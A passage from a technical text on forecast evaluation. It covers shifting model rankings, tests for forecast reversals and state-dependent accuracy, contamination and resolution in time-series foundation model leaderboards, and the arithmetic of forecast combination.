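| Latest 12 months | 5 | 12% |
| Latest 6 months | 3 | 21% |

The best choice depends on how often breaks happen, which a forecaster can rarely estimate well from one series.

An average can even hide a change completely. Rossi examined US inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and too high in later decades. Over the whole period these errors cancelled out, so a standard test for systematic errors detected none in either set of forecasts, with $p$-values of 0.81 and 0.80. When Rossi applied the same test to successive shorter windows, it detected systematic errors in both.

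### Asset prices as predictors in seven countries

In *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, Stock and Watson (2003) tested whether predictors that worked in one period also worked in the next. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with up to 43 variables per country. Most were asset prices in a broad sense, such as interest rates, share prices, exchange rates and the price of gold.

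The benchmark was an autoregression for inflation or output growth, and each candidate model added one predictor to it. Stock and Watson re-estimated the models on an expanding window and measured their forecast errors in two periods, 1971–84 and 1985–99. They divided each candidate's mean squared error by the benchmark's, so a relative error below 1 means the predictor improved the forecasts.

The next table covers the forecasts based on asset prices, four quarters ahead. There were 211 for inflation and 211 for output.

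| | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the benchmark in both periods | 6% | 10% |
| Only in 1971–84 | 18% | 21% |
| Only in 1985–99 | 29% | 16% |
| In neither | 46% | 53% |
| Expected in both if the periods were unrelated | 9% | 8% |

Predictors that beat the benchmark in the first period were not consistently more likely to beat it in the second. Inflation predictors that had beaten it had about a 24% chance of doing so again, compared with 39% for those that had failed. For output, the chances were 32% for predictors that had beaten the benchmark and 23% for those that had not.

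Small relative errors in the first period also didn't tend to be followed by small ones in the second. The correlation between the logarithms of the relative errors in the two periods was -0.22 for inflation and -0.21 for output. For all 1,080 available combinations of predictor, country and target, including predictors that weren't asset prices, it was -0.08.

These negative figures are a poor reason to choose models that did badly earlier. Many of the predictors are closely related, such as several interest rates from the same country, so 211 forecasts provide far fewer than 211 independent results. The pattern also had exceptions, although Stock and Watson don't describe any country as exempt from it. Of the 72 forecasts of Italian inflation four quarters ahead, 21% beat the benchmark in both periods, almost twice the 11% expected by chance.

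Some individual reversals were dramatic.

| Predictor and target | Relative error, 1971–84 | Relative error, 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|
| US term spread, output growth | 0.48 | 2.51 |
| German term spread, output growth | 0.51 | 1.09 |
| Growth of a narrow measure of US money, adjusted for inflation, output growth | 0.62 | 3.51 |
| Change in real commodity prices, US inflation | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| US capacity utilisation, inflation | 0.74 | 0.80 |

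The term spread is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and economists have long treated a negative spread as a warning of recession. Adding the spread to the US benchmark more than halved the mean squared error in the first period but multiplied the error by 2.5 in the second. Adding capacity utilisation, the share of industrial capacity in use, improved the forecasts in both periods.

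The term-spread model lost its advantage over the benchmark because the benchmark became more accurate. The benchmark's root mean squared error for US output growth dropped from 3.19 percentage points in the first period to 1.31 in the second, as growth became much steadier and easier to forecast from its own past. Combined with the relative errors, these figures imply that the term-spread model's error barely changed, from 2.2 points to 2.1, so a forecaster who monitored only that model's errors would not have noticed that it had fallen behind.

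### Why sampling error is not enough

Noise alone lowers the correlation between forecast accuracy in two periods, so Stock and Watson checked whether it could explain their results. Many of the improvements over the benchmark were statistically significant, which would be unlikely if the predictors had never worked. A test also rejected constant coefficients in 78% of the inflation equations with asset prices and 71% of the output equations.

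Their most direct check was a simulation. They fitted a small model to each of 788 combinations of predictor, country and target that had complete data. They then used the fitted models to generate 5,000 artificial pairs of series and repeated the forecasting exercise. Because they kept the coefficients constant within each pair, only sampling error could change a predictor's relative error between the two periods.

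| Change in relative error between the periods | Range of the middle 50% | Range of the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, stable coefficients | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Real data | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The actual changes were about three to four times as large as sampling error would produce under stable conditions. But the simulation also held the volatility of the data constant, while the benchmark's errors show that volatility fell sharply in several countries. Forecasts in the late 1980s used coefficients estimated partly from the turbulent 1970s, so the estimation error would have been large relative to the small errors of a calmer period. The simulation is therefore strong evidence that conditions changed, but not that every unstable ranking came from a change in the predictor's relationship to inflation or output.

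The standard in-sample test here is the Granger causality test, which checks whether a predictor's past values help predict the target beyond what the target's own past values can. The test was significant for 40% of all inflation predictors, but only 9% of the inflation forecasts two quarters ahead beat the benchmark in both periods. Significant predictors were no more likely than others to do so.

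### Persistence at the top and the bottom

*Persistence in forecasting performance and conditional combination strategies* (Aiolfi and Timmermann, 2006) reports a more favourable result with economic data from the same seven countries. It found strong persistence in performance among both the best and the worst of the linear and nonlinear time-series models it compared.

Transition frequencies are a common way to measure such persistence. The researcher sorts the models into groups by their early errors, sorts them again by their later errors, and counts how many stay in the same group. With four equal groups, 25% of the top group would stay there by chance. If the early and late losses are normally distributed with a correlation of one third, about 40% stay. That would be clear evidence of persistence, but most of the early leaders would have dropped out of the top group.

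Stock and Watson's result differs partly because of their study's design. Their two periods lasted about 15 years each, long enough for monetary policy and the volatility of the economy to change. A ranking can persist from one forecast to the next and still disappear over decades. Stock and Watson also counted whether each predictor beat a benchmark, and many relative errors were close to 1, so a small change could turn a success into a failure. When models are sorted into groups, identifying the reliably bad ones also counts as a success. In the M3 data, for example, stable rankings came mostly from methods that ignored seasonality.

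Persistence within groups doesn't make the top model a safe choice. *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2021) cites the 2006 paper, which Timmermann co-wrote, as evidence that past performance often predicts future performance poorly.

In *Relative performance persistence of financial forecasting models and its economic implications*, Poddig, Baitinger and Fieberg applied Aiolfi and Timmermann's method to forecasts of financial returns. Relative performance persisted in most groups in the ranking, but not in the top group. Many of the worst models in one period became the best in the next. In an investment simulation, investors did best on average when they relied on models from the middle of the ranking.

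Noise can explain why the top models lost their lead, since returns are very hard to predict and the winners are often lucky. It less easily explains why the worst models became the best. One possibility is that some models make bold forecasts, which produce small errors when the market moves as they predict and large errors when it doesn't. These models would alternate between the top and the bottom, while cautious models would stay in the middle. If so, a model's rank reflects the boldness of its forecasts more than its skill.

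### Finding a reversal in past errors

A Diebold–Mariano test checks whether two models were equally accurate on average, so it can miss a reversal in the middle of the sample. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, designed the fluctuation test to find one. For two models with $n$ pairs of forecasts, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the loss differential $d_t$ for each forecast, after estimating both models on a sliding training window.
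2. Choose a length $m$, such as 30% of $n$, and add up the differentials over every stretch of $m$ consecutive forecasts.
3. Divide each sum by $\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the differential's variance that allows for autocorrelation. The result is
$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=t-m/2+1}^{t+m/2} d_j.$$
4. Plot $F_t$ over time, with an upper and a lower boundary line. If the plot crosses either line, reject the hypothesis that the models were equally accurate throughout.

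The lines must be further apart than the usual ±1.96 because the plot has many chances to cross them. When $m$ is 30% of $n$, they are at about ±3.0 for a 5% test.

Suppose A is better than B by 0.8 standard deviations of the differential for 60 months, and then B is better by the same amount for another 60. The average differential over the full period is zero, so a Diebold–Mariano test would typically find no difference. With $m = 36$ and no correction for autocorrelation, $F_t$ reaches about 3.7 in one half and -3.7 in the other, so it crosses both lines.

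The correction for autocorrelation can undo this success. A long run of positive differentials followed by a long run of negative ones looks like strong autocorrelation, which raises $\hat\sigma$. If the estimate covers ten months of autocorrelation with the usual declining weights, the peak in the example drops from 3.7 to 1.8, and even an enormous reversal would raise it only to 1.9. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, criticised the test's low power and proposed testing for changes in the mean of the differential instead. Changes in volatility can also distort the results, and *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* develops versions of the fluctuation test that allow for them.

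Giacomini and Rossi offer a more specialised test that detects a single permanent reversal and estimates its date. *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (2010), the published version of their paper, calls it the one-time reversal test. Both tests describe the past, so a forecaster who learns that B overtook A five years ago still has to judge whether B's lead will last. Neither test will find a very recent reversal, because it will have affected too few errors.

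### Linking relative accuracy to the state of the economy

Some changes in ranking are recurrent rather than permanent. One model may be better in recessions and another in expansions, so an average over both says little about which to use today. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed testing whether information available at the forecast origin predicts the loss differential. Let $d_{t+1}$ be A's loss minus B's, so that a positive value favours B. The hypothesis of equal conditional accuracy is

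$$E[d_{t+1} \mid \text{information at time } t] = 0.$$

The test has four steps:

1. Forecast with both models from successive origins, using a sliding training window of fixed length, and calculate the differentials.
2. Choose a list $h_t$ of $q$ variables known at the origin. It usually contains the constant 1 and one or more indicators, such as whether the economy is in recession or how large the last differential was.
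3. Multiply each differential by the variables known when the forecast was made, and average the products over the $n$ forecasts to get $\bar z$.
4. Calculate $n\,\bar z^\top \hat V^{-1}\bar z$, where $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the products. If the models are equally accurate whatever the values of $h_t$, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom.

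When the test uses a constant and one indicator, a statistic above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. With only the constant, the test compares average accuracy, as the Diebold–Mariano test does.

Suppose a forecaster compares models A and B over 240 months, 30 of them in recession. B's loss averages 8 lower than A's in recessions and 2 higher in expansions, and the monthly differentials vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 12. Over the whole period, A's loss averages 0.75 lower, which is less than one standard error, so the average test finds no significant difference. The conditional test statistic is about 15, far above the threshold for significance.

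A regression of the differential on the same variables shows which model to choose. Here it would give about

$$\hat d_{t+1} = -2 + 10 \times \text{recession}_t,$$

so the forecaster would use A in expansions and B in recessions. Compared with always using A, this lowers the average loss by 1, provided that the forecaster recognises every recession at once. In the US, the official dates of recessions come out with a delay. A forecaster who recognised only half of the recession months, and mistook 5% of the other months for recessions, would gain only 0.41.

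Giacomini and White's test compares forecasting methods, including each model's estimation procedure and the length of its training window. This suits a forecaster choosing between two methods as they stand, but the result may not apply to the same models with a longer training window.

### Predicting which model will win next

*Predicting relative forecasting performance* (Granziera and Sekhposyan, 2018) applied the conditional test to US industrial production and inflation. It compared an autoregression with 117 alternatives, each adding one economic variable. The models used sliding ten-year training windows to forecast one and 12 months ahead, from 1970 to early 2016.

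Over the whole period, few differences in average accuracy were significant, and most of these favoured the autoregression. The conditional test showed many more significant differences, especially for industrial production a year ahead. Most of the alternatives did better when the economy was in recession, credit was tight or uncertainty was high. For example, adding housing starts improved one-month-ahead forecasts of industrial production during recessions. When Granziera and Sekhposyan adjusted for the large number of tests, they found far fewer significant differences, but still more with the conditional test than with the average one.

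They then tried to use these patterns to choose between models. At each forecast origin, they regressed the latest ten years of differentials on one indicator and used whichever model the regression predicted would be more accurate. The table shows the number of alternatives, out of 117, for which this switching rule beat the autoregression, averaged over the indicators.

| | One month ahead | 12 months ahead |
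|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 59 | 66 |
| Inflation | 29 | 40 |

The largest reduction in root mean squared error was 21%. That was the best result from thousands of combinations of model, indicator, target and horizon, so it overstates what a forecaster could have expected from choosing one in advance. For inflation, switching with most of the alternatives did not beat the autoregression. The exercise also used revised data, which a forecaster wouldn't have had at the time.

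The models' recent relative performance was the most dependable indicator for forecasts 12 months ahead. This fits Aiolfi and Timmermann's finding of persistence and suggests that a recent ranking is informative even when one from 15 years earlier is not. Switching only when the regression was statistically significant gave slightly worse results, because the rule then kept the autoregression too often.

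An indicator's effect may appear only beyond some threshold, such as very low economic growth. *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence* (Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2021) develops a test that doesn't require the forecaster to know the threshold. The test tries many possible thresholds and uses stricter critical values to allow for the search. The paper applies it to forecasts of the US equity premium, the return on shares above that of a safe investment, from 1966 to 2011. The term spread wasn't a useful predictor on average, but forecasts using it beat the historical mean when economic growth was low. In forecasts of industrial production from 1971 to 2019, job vacancies and new orders for durable goods helped when financial conditions were tight.

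For the equity premium, neither the fluctuation test nor Giacomini and White's test found the pattern. The recession example above shows how the fluctuation test can miss it. In a 36-month window with a 12-month recession, B leads by 8 during the recession but by only 1.3 on average over the window. With a standard deviation of 12, the window's $F_t$ is about 0.7, far below the boundary. Odendahl and colleagues note that the gains from the financial predictors were small, so finding a pattern doesn't mean an investor could have profited much from it.

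*Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments* (Richter and Smetanina, 2020) distinguishes between which model did better in the past and which will do better next. Its example compares two models of IBM's share price volatility that differ only in the assumed distribution of the errors. With data from 2006 to 2017, a Diebold–Mariano test favoured one model, the other or neither, depending on where the validation window began. Searching over starting points produces some false positives even when relative accuracy is constant, but a real change in relative accuracy can also make the result depend on the starting point.

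To choose a model for the next period, Richter and Smetanina estimate how the mean and variance of the difference in loss between two models have changed over time, then use these estimates to forecast the probability that one model will have the smaller loss. They regard a model as the likely winner only if this probability is above 50% and its confidence interval excludes 50%. The method assumes that relative accuracy changes smoothly, so a sudden break would make the forecast less reliable. The probability of winning also doesn't account for the size of the difference in loss. A model that wins by 1 in 60% of months and loses by 3 in the other 40% wins more often, but its average loss is 0.6 higher than the other model's.

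Zhu and Timmermann worked out when switching between two forecasts can reduce the mean squared error. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the forecasts and $e_A$ and $e_B$ their errors. The difference between the squared errors is

$$e_A^2 - e_B^2 = (f_B - f_A)(e_A + e_B).$$

An indicator has to predict this product, but it doesn't have to predict either error on its own. A recession indicator, for instance, may predict that sales will be closer to B's forecast than to A's without predicting whether they will be above or below A's. Switching is also pointless if one model is better in every state. If the two models differ only slightly or the indicator is weak, errors in estimating the switching rule can reduce accuracy more than switching improves it.

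For US inflation, Zhu and Timmermann switched between survey forecasts and the Federal Reserve's forecasts. The resulting errors were significantly lower than those of the worse source and at least as low as those of the better one. For US stock returns, where both the predictors and the indicators were weak, switching beat the larger models but did slightly worse than always forecasting the historical mean.

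## Pretrained forecasting models and live leaderboards

A pretrained forecasting model, also called a time series foundation model, is a neural network trained on some time series, such as electricity demand, weather and web traffic, and then used to forecast others without further training. The user gives the model the latest values of a new series, called the context, and it predicts the values that follow. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

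Amazon's Chronos-2 first puts every context on a common scale. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Calculate the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the context.
2. Subtract $m$ from each value and divide by $s$.
3. Use the network $g$ to predict the next values on this scale.
4. Multiply the predictions by $s$ and add $m$.

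For a context $x$, the forecast is therefore

$$f(x) = s\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right) + m.$$

Suppose a shop's last four months of sales were 180, 200, 220 and 200, though a real context may have hundreds of values. The mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 14.1. If the network predicts 0.5, the forecast is half a standard deviation above the mean, or 207. A shop with ten times the sales would give the network the same input, but its forecast would be 2,071.

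People often choose a pretrained model from a public leaderboard, which ranks models by their errors on a collection of datasets. The ranking helps them only if it also holds for different series and a later period. It can also be wrong if the pretraining data included the test data.

Testing the models on private data doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a shop runs a rolling test from early 2020 with a model pretrained on data up to 2024. The shop's sales weren't in the pretraining data, but many other series covering the pandemic were. The usual precautions against leakage can't help, because the leak happened before the shop obtained the model.

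### How test data get into pretraining

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets used for 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been part of any model's training data. For example, a dataset on Australian electricity demand was training data for one model, Lag-Llama, and test data for Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2. Duplicates are hard to find because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. Another dataset in the same public archive, Elecdemand, is part of the Australian data divided by 1,000.

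A model can also benefit from training on related series that cover the test period. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid without any metro data in training. Its mean absolute error was 439 when the training data for buses, roads and trains stopped before the test period, and 248 when they continued through it.

Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the metro, so Meyer and colleagues tested whether a few related series among many would also help. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven share indices, and used it to forecast the US S&P 500 in 2020. One version used index data up to December 2019, and the other used data up to December 2020, which included the pandemic crash. Up to 1 May, the average error was about 217 without the later data and 190 with them. After that, the two versions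 were almost equally accurate. The experiment shows that a few related series can leak useful information, but it covered only one crash and used a model far smaller than the commercial ones.

For a fair comparison, Meyer and colleagues want new test data from after every model's latest training date. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from recent data, warns that information can leak even when the training and test periods are separate, because later values depend on earlier ones. This is less of a problem when the training period comes before the test period, since a model in real use also has information about the past.

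### How much contamination helps

*TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for contamination by giving a model a little extra training on the suspect dataset. If the model's error falls quickly while its parameters hardly change, its pretraining data may have included that dataset. A low error alone doesn't prove contamination, because some series are easy to forecast. Easy datasets also produce quick gains, so the method compares the model with reference models that had no pretraining on time series.

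In tests of six pretrained models on 137 datasets, the best version of the method had a balanced accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels came from the developers' own descriptions of their training data, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Li and colleagues also applied the method to 50 datasets from the *It's TIME* benchmark, all collected after the models' release, and it classified 97% of the 300 combinations of model and dataset as uncontaminated. This shows that false alarms are rare, but a method that misses much of the contamination could produce the same result.

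Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the benefit of contamination directly. They compared Chronos's loss on 299 stretches of daily rainfall, which they had matched value by value to its training files, with its loss on 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in the files. All four sizes of the model had slightly higher loss on the gauges in the training data, whereas a benefit from contamination should have made it lower. Five models from other families also had higher losses on these gauges, although their listed training data included neither group, so the gauges were probably harder to forecast.

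After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues put the upper limit on any benefit at 5.2% of the loss, or 5.7% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. The study could reliably have detected only a benefit of 11.5% or more, and the limits are lower than that partly because the observed difference went against a benefit. The limits also don't cover any benefit that both groups share from training on other records of the same storms.

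The researchers then continued training six models with copies of rainfall records added to the training data. Exact copies detectably improved the models after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, except for Salesforce's Moirai, which never detectably improved. Chronos's original pretraining had covered each day of the gauge records only about once, which helps explain the small effect. Google's TimesFM also improved when the added series were only similar to the test series.

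These results don't show that contamination is harmless in general. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Moirai scored worse on most of the affected datasets after researchers retrained it without data from their benchmark. Yang and colleagues also found that a simple comparison of old and new data can mislead. Rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, and this difference was about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges.

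### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

A live benchmark avoids contamination by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from 17 public data streams, including air quality, river flow, bicycle hire and cryptocurrency prices. The benchmark scores each model only on outcomes that occur after it joins. The June 2026 results cover eight pretrained and four classical models on the ten streams without gaps.

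The table gives each model's rank, averaged over the ten streams. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the accuracy of the probabilities a model assigns to all possible outcomes, while RMSE measures only the accuracy of its central forecast.

| Model | Average rank by CRPS | Average rank by RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 2.30 | 4.70 |
| Toto-1.0 | 2.95 | 10.70 |
| Sundial | 3.15 | 6.40 |
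| Chronos-Bolt | 3.90 | 7.10 |
| TabPFN-TS | 4.70 | 5.80 |
| TiRex | 7.05 | 4.00 |
| Chronos-2 | 7.25 | 3.80 |
| ARIMA | 8.70 | 7.45 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 9.20 | 3.30 |
| Moving average | 9.35 | 7.75 |
| Exponential smoothing | 9.45 | 8.00 |
| Seasonal naive | 10.00 | 9.00 |

On three leaderboards with fixed historical data, Chronos-2 ranks first by CRPS, followed by TiRex and TimesFM. In the live results, these three have the worst CRPS ranks of the pretrained models. Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal largely to the models' poor robustness to changing conditions.

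The same three models take the first three places in the RMSE column, which casts doubt on that explanation. Among the eight pretrained models, the rank correlation between the two columns is -0.74, so changing the measure almost reverses the order within the same month. Oddly, TimesFM had the best central forecasts but ranked below ARIMA on CRPS. The benchmark has to convert each model's output into a common set of probabilities, which may have put some models at a disadvantage.

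Wen and colleagues also ranked all 12 models by CRPS in each of weeks 27 to 30. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and TabPFN-TS each led for one week. None of them had led in June, when TimesFM was ninth. The rankings changed a lot within a few weeks, and a difference in which data or forecasts entered the weekly scores could explain part of the change.

Luck alone could easily produce four different leaders in four weeks. If eight models were equally good and the results were independent from week to week, there would be a 41% chance of a different leader each week. Average ranks over ten datasets are also noisy. If 12 models were ranked at random on each of ten independent datasets, the difference between two models' average ranks would have a standard deviation of 1.6 places. In June, the average ranks of the top four models by RMSE were within 1.4 places of each other.

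We could measure this noise by randomly splitting each week's forecasts into two halves and ranking the models on each half. Both halves cover the same week, so any disagreement between the rankings is noise. If rankings from equally large samples of different weeks disagree more than that, the weeks differ in some way, although a single storm or market crash could be enough to cause the difference.

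*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) is another live benchmark. Models forecast hourly to monthly counts of events, such as code submissions and new followers, for 400 popular projects on GitHub, a software development platform. In a snapshot up to 12 February 2026, four pretrained models ranked above seven simpler methods.

| | Average rank by MASE | Average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
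| TiRex | 2.94 | 4.22 |
| TimesFM | 2.98 | 2.04 |
| Moirai | 3.03 | 4.17 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.34 | 4.35 |
| Best simpler method | 5.39 | 5.84 |

The gap between the two groups is clear, but the first three models by MASE are only 0.09 places apart. The daily and weekly tests began on 4 January and the hourly ones on 8 February, so Garza and colleagues rightly expect the order to shift as results accumulate. TimesFM came first by CRPS here but ninth on LiveHouse-TS in June. The two benchmarks use different data and also collect and score forecasts differently.

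### The smallest difference a leaderboard can detect

Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated how far apart two models must be for a leaderboard to distinguish them reliably. They call this distance the leaderboard's resolution. Their main example is GIFT-Eval, which in September 2026 ranked 128 entries by their average rank over 97 tests. The calculation has four steps:

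1. For two neighbouring entries, calculate the difference in rank on every test and average the differences.
2. Estimate the standard error of that average. The 97 tests use only 28 datasets, and results on the same dataset tend to move together, so the estimate treats datasets rather than tests as independent.
3. Multiply the standard error by about 3. This gives the true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.
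4. Repeat this for the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten and take the median.

The multiplier is the sum of two values from the $t$-distribution:

$$\text{resolution of a pair} = (t_{0.975} + t_{0.80}) \times \text{standard error}.$$

For the fourth- and fifth-place entries, the values are 2.11 and 0.86 and the standard error is 2.24, so the resolution is 6.7 places. The gap between them is only 0.91 places. The median resolution is 6.8 places and the median gap is also 0.91, while the top ten spans only 11 places. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets, so detecting a gap of 0.91 places would take about 48 times as many datasets, or more than 1,300.

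By 13 November, GIFT-Eval had 170 entries. The resolution had worsened to 17.3 places and the median gap had shrunk to 0.48.

The leader in September was 4.25 places ahead of the second entry. That gap is too small to detect reliably, but it is still some evidence that the leader is better, because if the two were equally good, the leader would be at least that far ahead about 9% of the time. The leader has probably also had some luck, since it came top of a list of 128.

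Such small gaps also make contamination matter more. When Sikder and Pillutla ranked the entries by the geometric mean of their errors, neighbours in the top ten typically differed by less than 0.5%. Contamination could therefore change the order even if its benefit were well below the 5% limit from the rain gauges, though the two percentages are based on different losses.

The next table divides each leaderboard's resolution by its median gap. A ratio above 1 means the typical gap is too small to detect reliably.

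| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Ratio | Neighbouring pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 datasets | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 39 families of datasets | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 sources | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 datasets | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM, each series separate | 2,554 series | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, grouped by domain | 23 groups | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

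BOOM, which uses data from monitoring computer systems, is the exception only if each of its 2,554 series counts as an independent source. If the same models tend to do best on series from the same domain, the grouped figures are more realistic. Even a precise ranking on BOOM may not apply to retail sales or electricity demand.

New entrants can also reverse the order of two existing entries, even when neither one's forecasts change. Suppose B beats A on two datasets and A beats B on a third. Then C and D join, and both do worse than A and B on the first two datasets but fall between them on the third.

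| | Ranks on the three datasets | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| A, before | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| B, before | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 |
| A, after | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| B, after | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 |

A now ranks above B. The same thing happened on GIFT-Eval on 7 September 2026, when three unrelated entries joined. The average ranks of limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent went from 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 to 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15, which reversed their order. Sikder and Pillutla found 43 such reversals between pairs in the top tens of four leaderboards. These occurred in 31 of 226 updates.

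Ranking by the geometric mean of scaled errors prevents these reversals, because an entry's score doesn't depend on the other entries. But it gives large errors more influence. In 28 of the 45 pairs in GIFT-Eval's top ten, a single dataset accounted for more than half of the estimated variance.

Context length also affects accuracy, but the leaderboards don't record it. When Sikder and Pillutla cut the context to 512 values, the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto rose by 15%, while the errors of GIFT-Eval's top ten differed by only about 12%.

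### Does a larger shift do more harm?

A forecaster might try to predict when a pretrained model will forecast poorly by measuring how much the data have changed. Bishi and colleagues tested this with Chronos-2 and TimesFM on three sets of road traffic data. In each set, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with another, which gave nine shifts. Their main measure of a shift's size was the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values would have to move to match the distribution of the other.

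The size of the shift didn't predict a loss of accuracy. In seven of the nine cases, the models' errors fell after the shift. The correlation between the size of the shift and the change in error was -0.47, which isn't significant with nine cases. It was partly due to off-peak traffic, which differs a lot from peak traffic but is easier to forecast. When the researchers measured the models' errors relative to those of a simple historical average, the correlation was 0.02.

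Weekends in San Diego had the smallest distance of that dataset's three shifts, yet Chronos-2's error rose by 29% and TimesFM's by 8%. The scaling of the context helps explain this. For any positive $a$ and any $b$, the forecasting formula above implies

$$f(ax+b) = a f(x) + b.$$

If every reading falls by 100 vehicles, the Wasserstein distance is 100, but the forecasts also fall by 100, so the errors stay the same. A change in the daily pattern can make the forecasts much worse even when the distance is small.

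The San Diego ranking also changed at weekends. Chronos-2 was the second most accurate of six models on weekdays but fifth at weekends. The historical average had a weekend error of 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2. Separate weekday and weekend scores would have shown this change, which a validation window with only weekdays would have missed.

The study covers only traffic data and two pretrained models. Bishi and colleagues also cite a comparison across datasets in which Wasserstein distance and loss had a correlation above 0.60. Distance may therefore be better at predicting which datasets are hard for a model than which changes within one dataset will harm its performance.

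### Recent and old scores of language models

Language models raise a similar problem because developers usually report one average score over test questions from many years. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, split the questions by date instead. They tested 19 language models on 12 benchmarks in fields such as medicine, law and patents, then treated each model's scores as a time series and forecast its next score. The table gives the mean absolute errors in points on a 100-point scale.

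| Forecast of the next score | Yearly scores | Monthly scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The latest yearly score predicted the next one much better than the average did, and errors grew steadily with the age of the score used. For monthly scores, which are noisier, exponential smoothing and Chronos-2 predicted better than the latest score alone.

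The average can also preserve an outdated ranking. On a benchmark for classifying scientific papers, it picked a version of Llama 3.1 in all 11 years tested, although a version of Qwen3 was best in ten of them. Across the benchmarks, Chronos-2 and the latest yearly score both picked the best model more often than the average did. They also roughly halved the share of choices more than two points worse than the best model.

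The language models were released after most of the "future" years in this experiment, so their training data may have included some of the questions. Thomas and colleagues addressed this with LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new programming problems. There, the latest monthly score had a 45% lower error than the average of earlier scores. When they used only problems newer than each model's training data, the reduction was still 39%.

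On the 12 benchmarks, the latest monthly score predicted the next score more accurately than the average did, but it was worse at picking the best model. Thomas and colleagues found that most of the latest score's advantage in accuracy came from errors common to all the models, such as those that arose when one month's questions were harder for every model. Without those errors, its advantage over the average shrank from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2's shrank only from 38% to 23%.

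## Combining models and re-selecting them

An early ranking can be informative but still not reliable enough to justify using one model for every forecast. In that case, the forecaster can average several models' forecasts, or use one model at a time and repeat the selection as new errors come in.

### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose forecasts A and B are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero in the long run. Their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $c$. The error of the equal-weight average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

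$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + 2c\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{4}.$$

Let A be the better forecast and let $r = \sigma_B/\sigma_A$. The average beats A if this variance is below $\sigma_A^2$, which is the case when $r^2 + 2cr < 3$, or

$$r < \sqrt{c^2+3} - c.$$

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the average if A and B both have a variance of 1 | How much larger B's standard deviation can be before A alone is better |
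|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 5% |

Suppose model A's errors have a variance of 1, model B's errors have a standard deviation 20% larger, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The average of the two forecasts then has an error variance of 0.91, so even a forecaster who knew that A was better would do better to average it with B than to use it alone. With a correlation of 0.9, the average would have an error variance of 1.15, and A alone would be better.

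The formula leaves out bias. If both forecasts are 5 too low on average, their average is also 5 too low, but if one is too low and the other too high, the biases partly cancel.

Adding more forecasts to an average helps less and less. If $m$ forecasts have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $c$, the error variance of their average is $\sigma^2(c + (1-c)/m)$. With $c = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this variance falls from 1 for a single forecast to 0.75 for two and 0.67 for three, and it never goes below 0.5.

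### Why estimated weights can do worse than equal ones

When one forecast is better than the other, equal weights are not ideal. The weight on A that minimises the variance is

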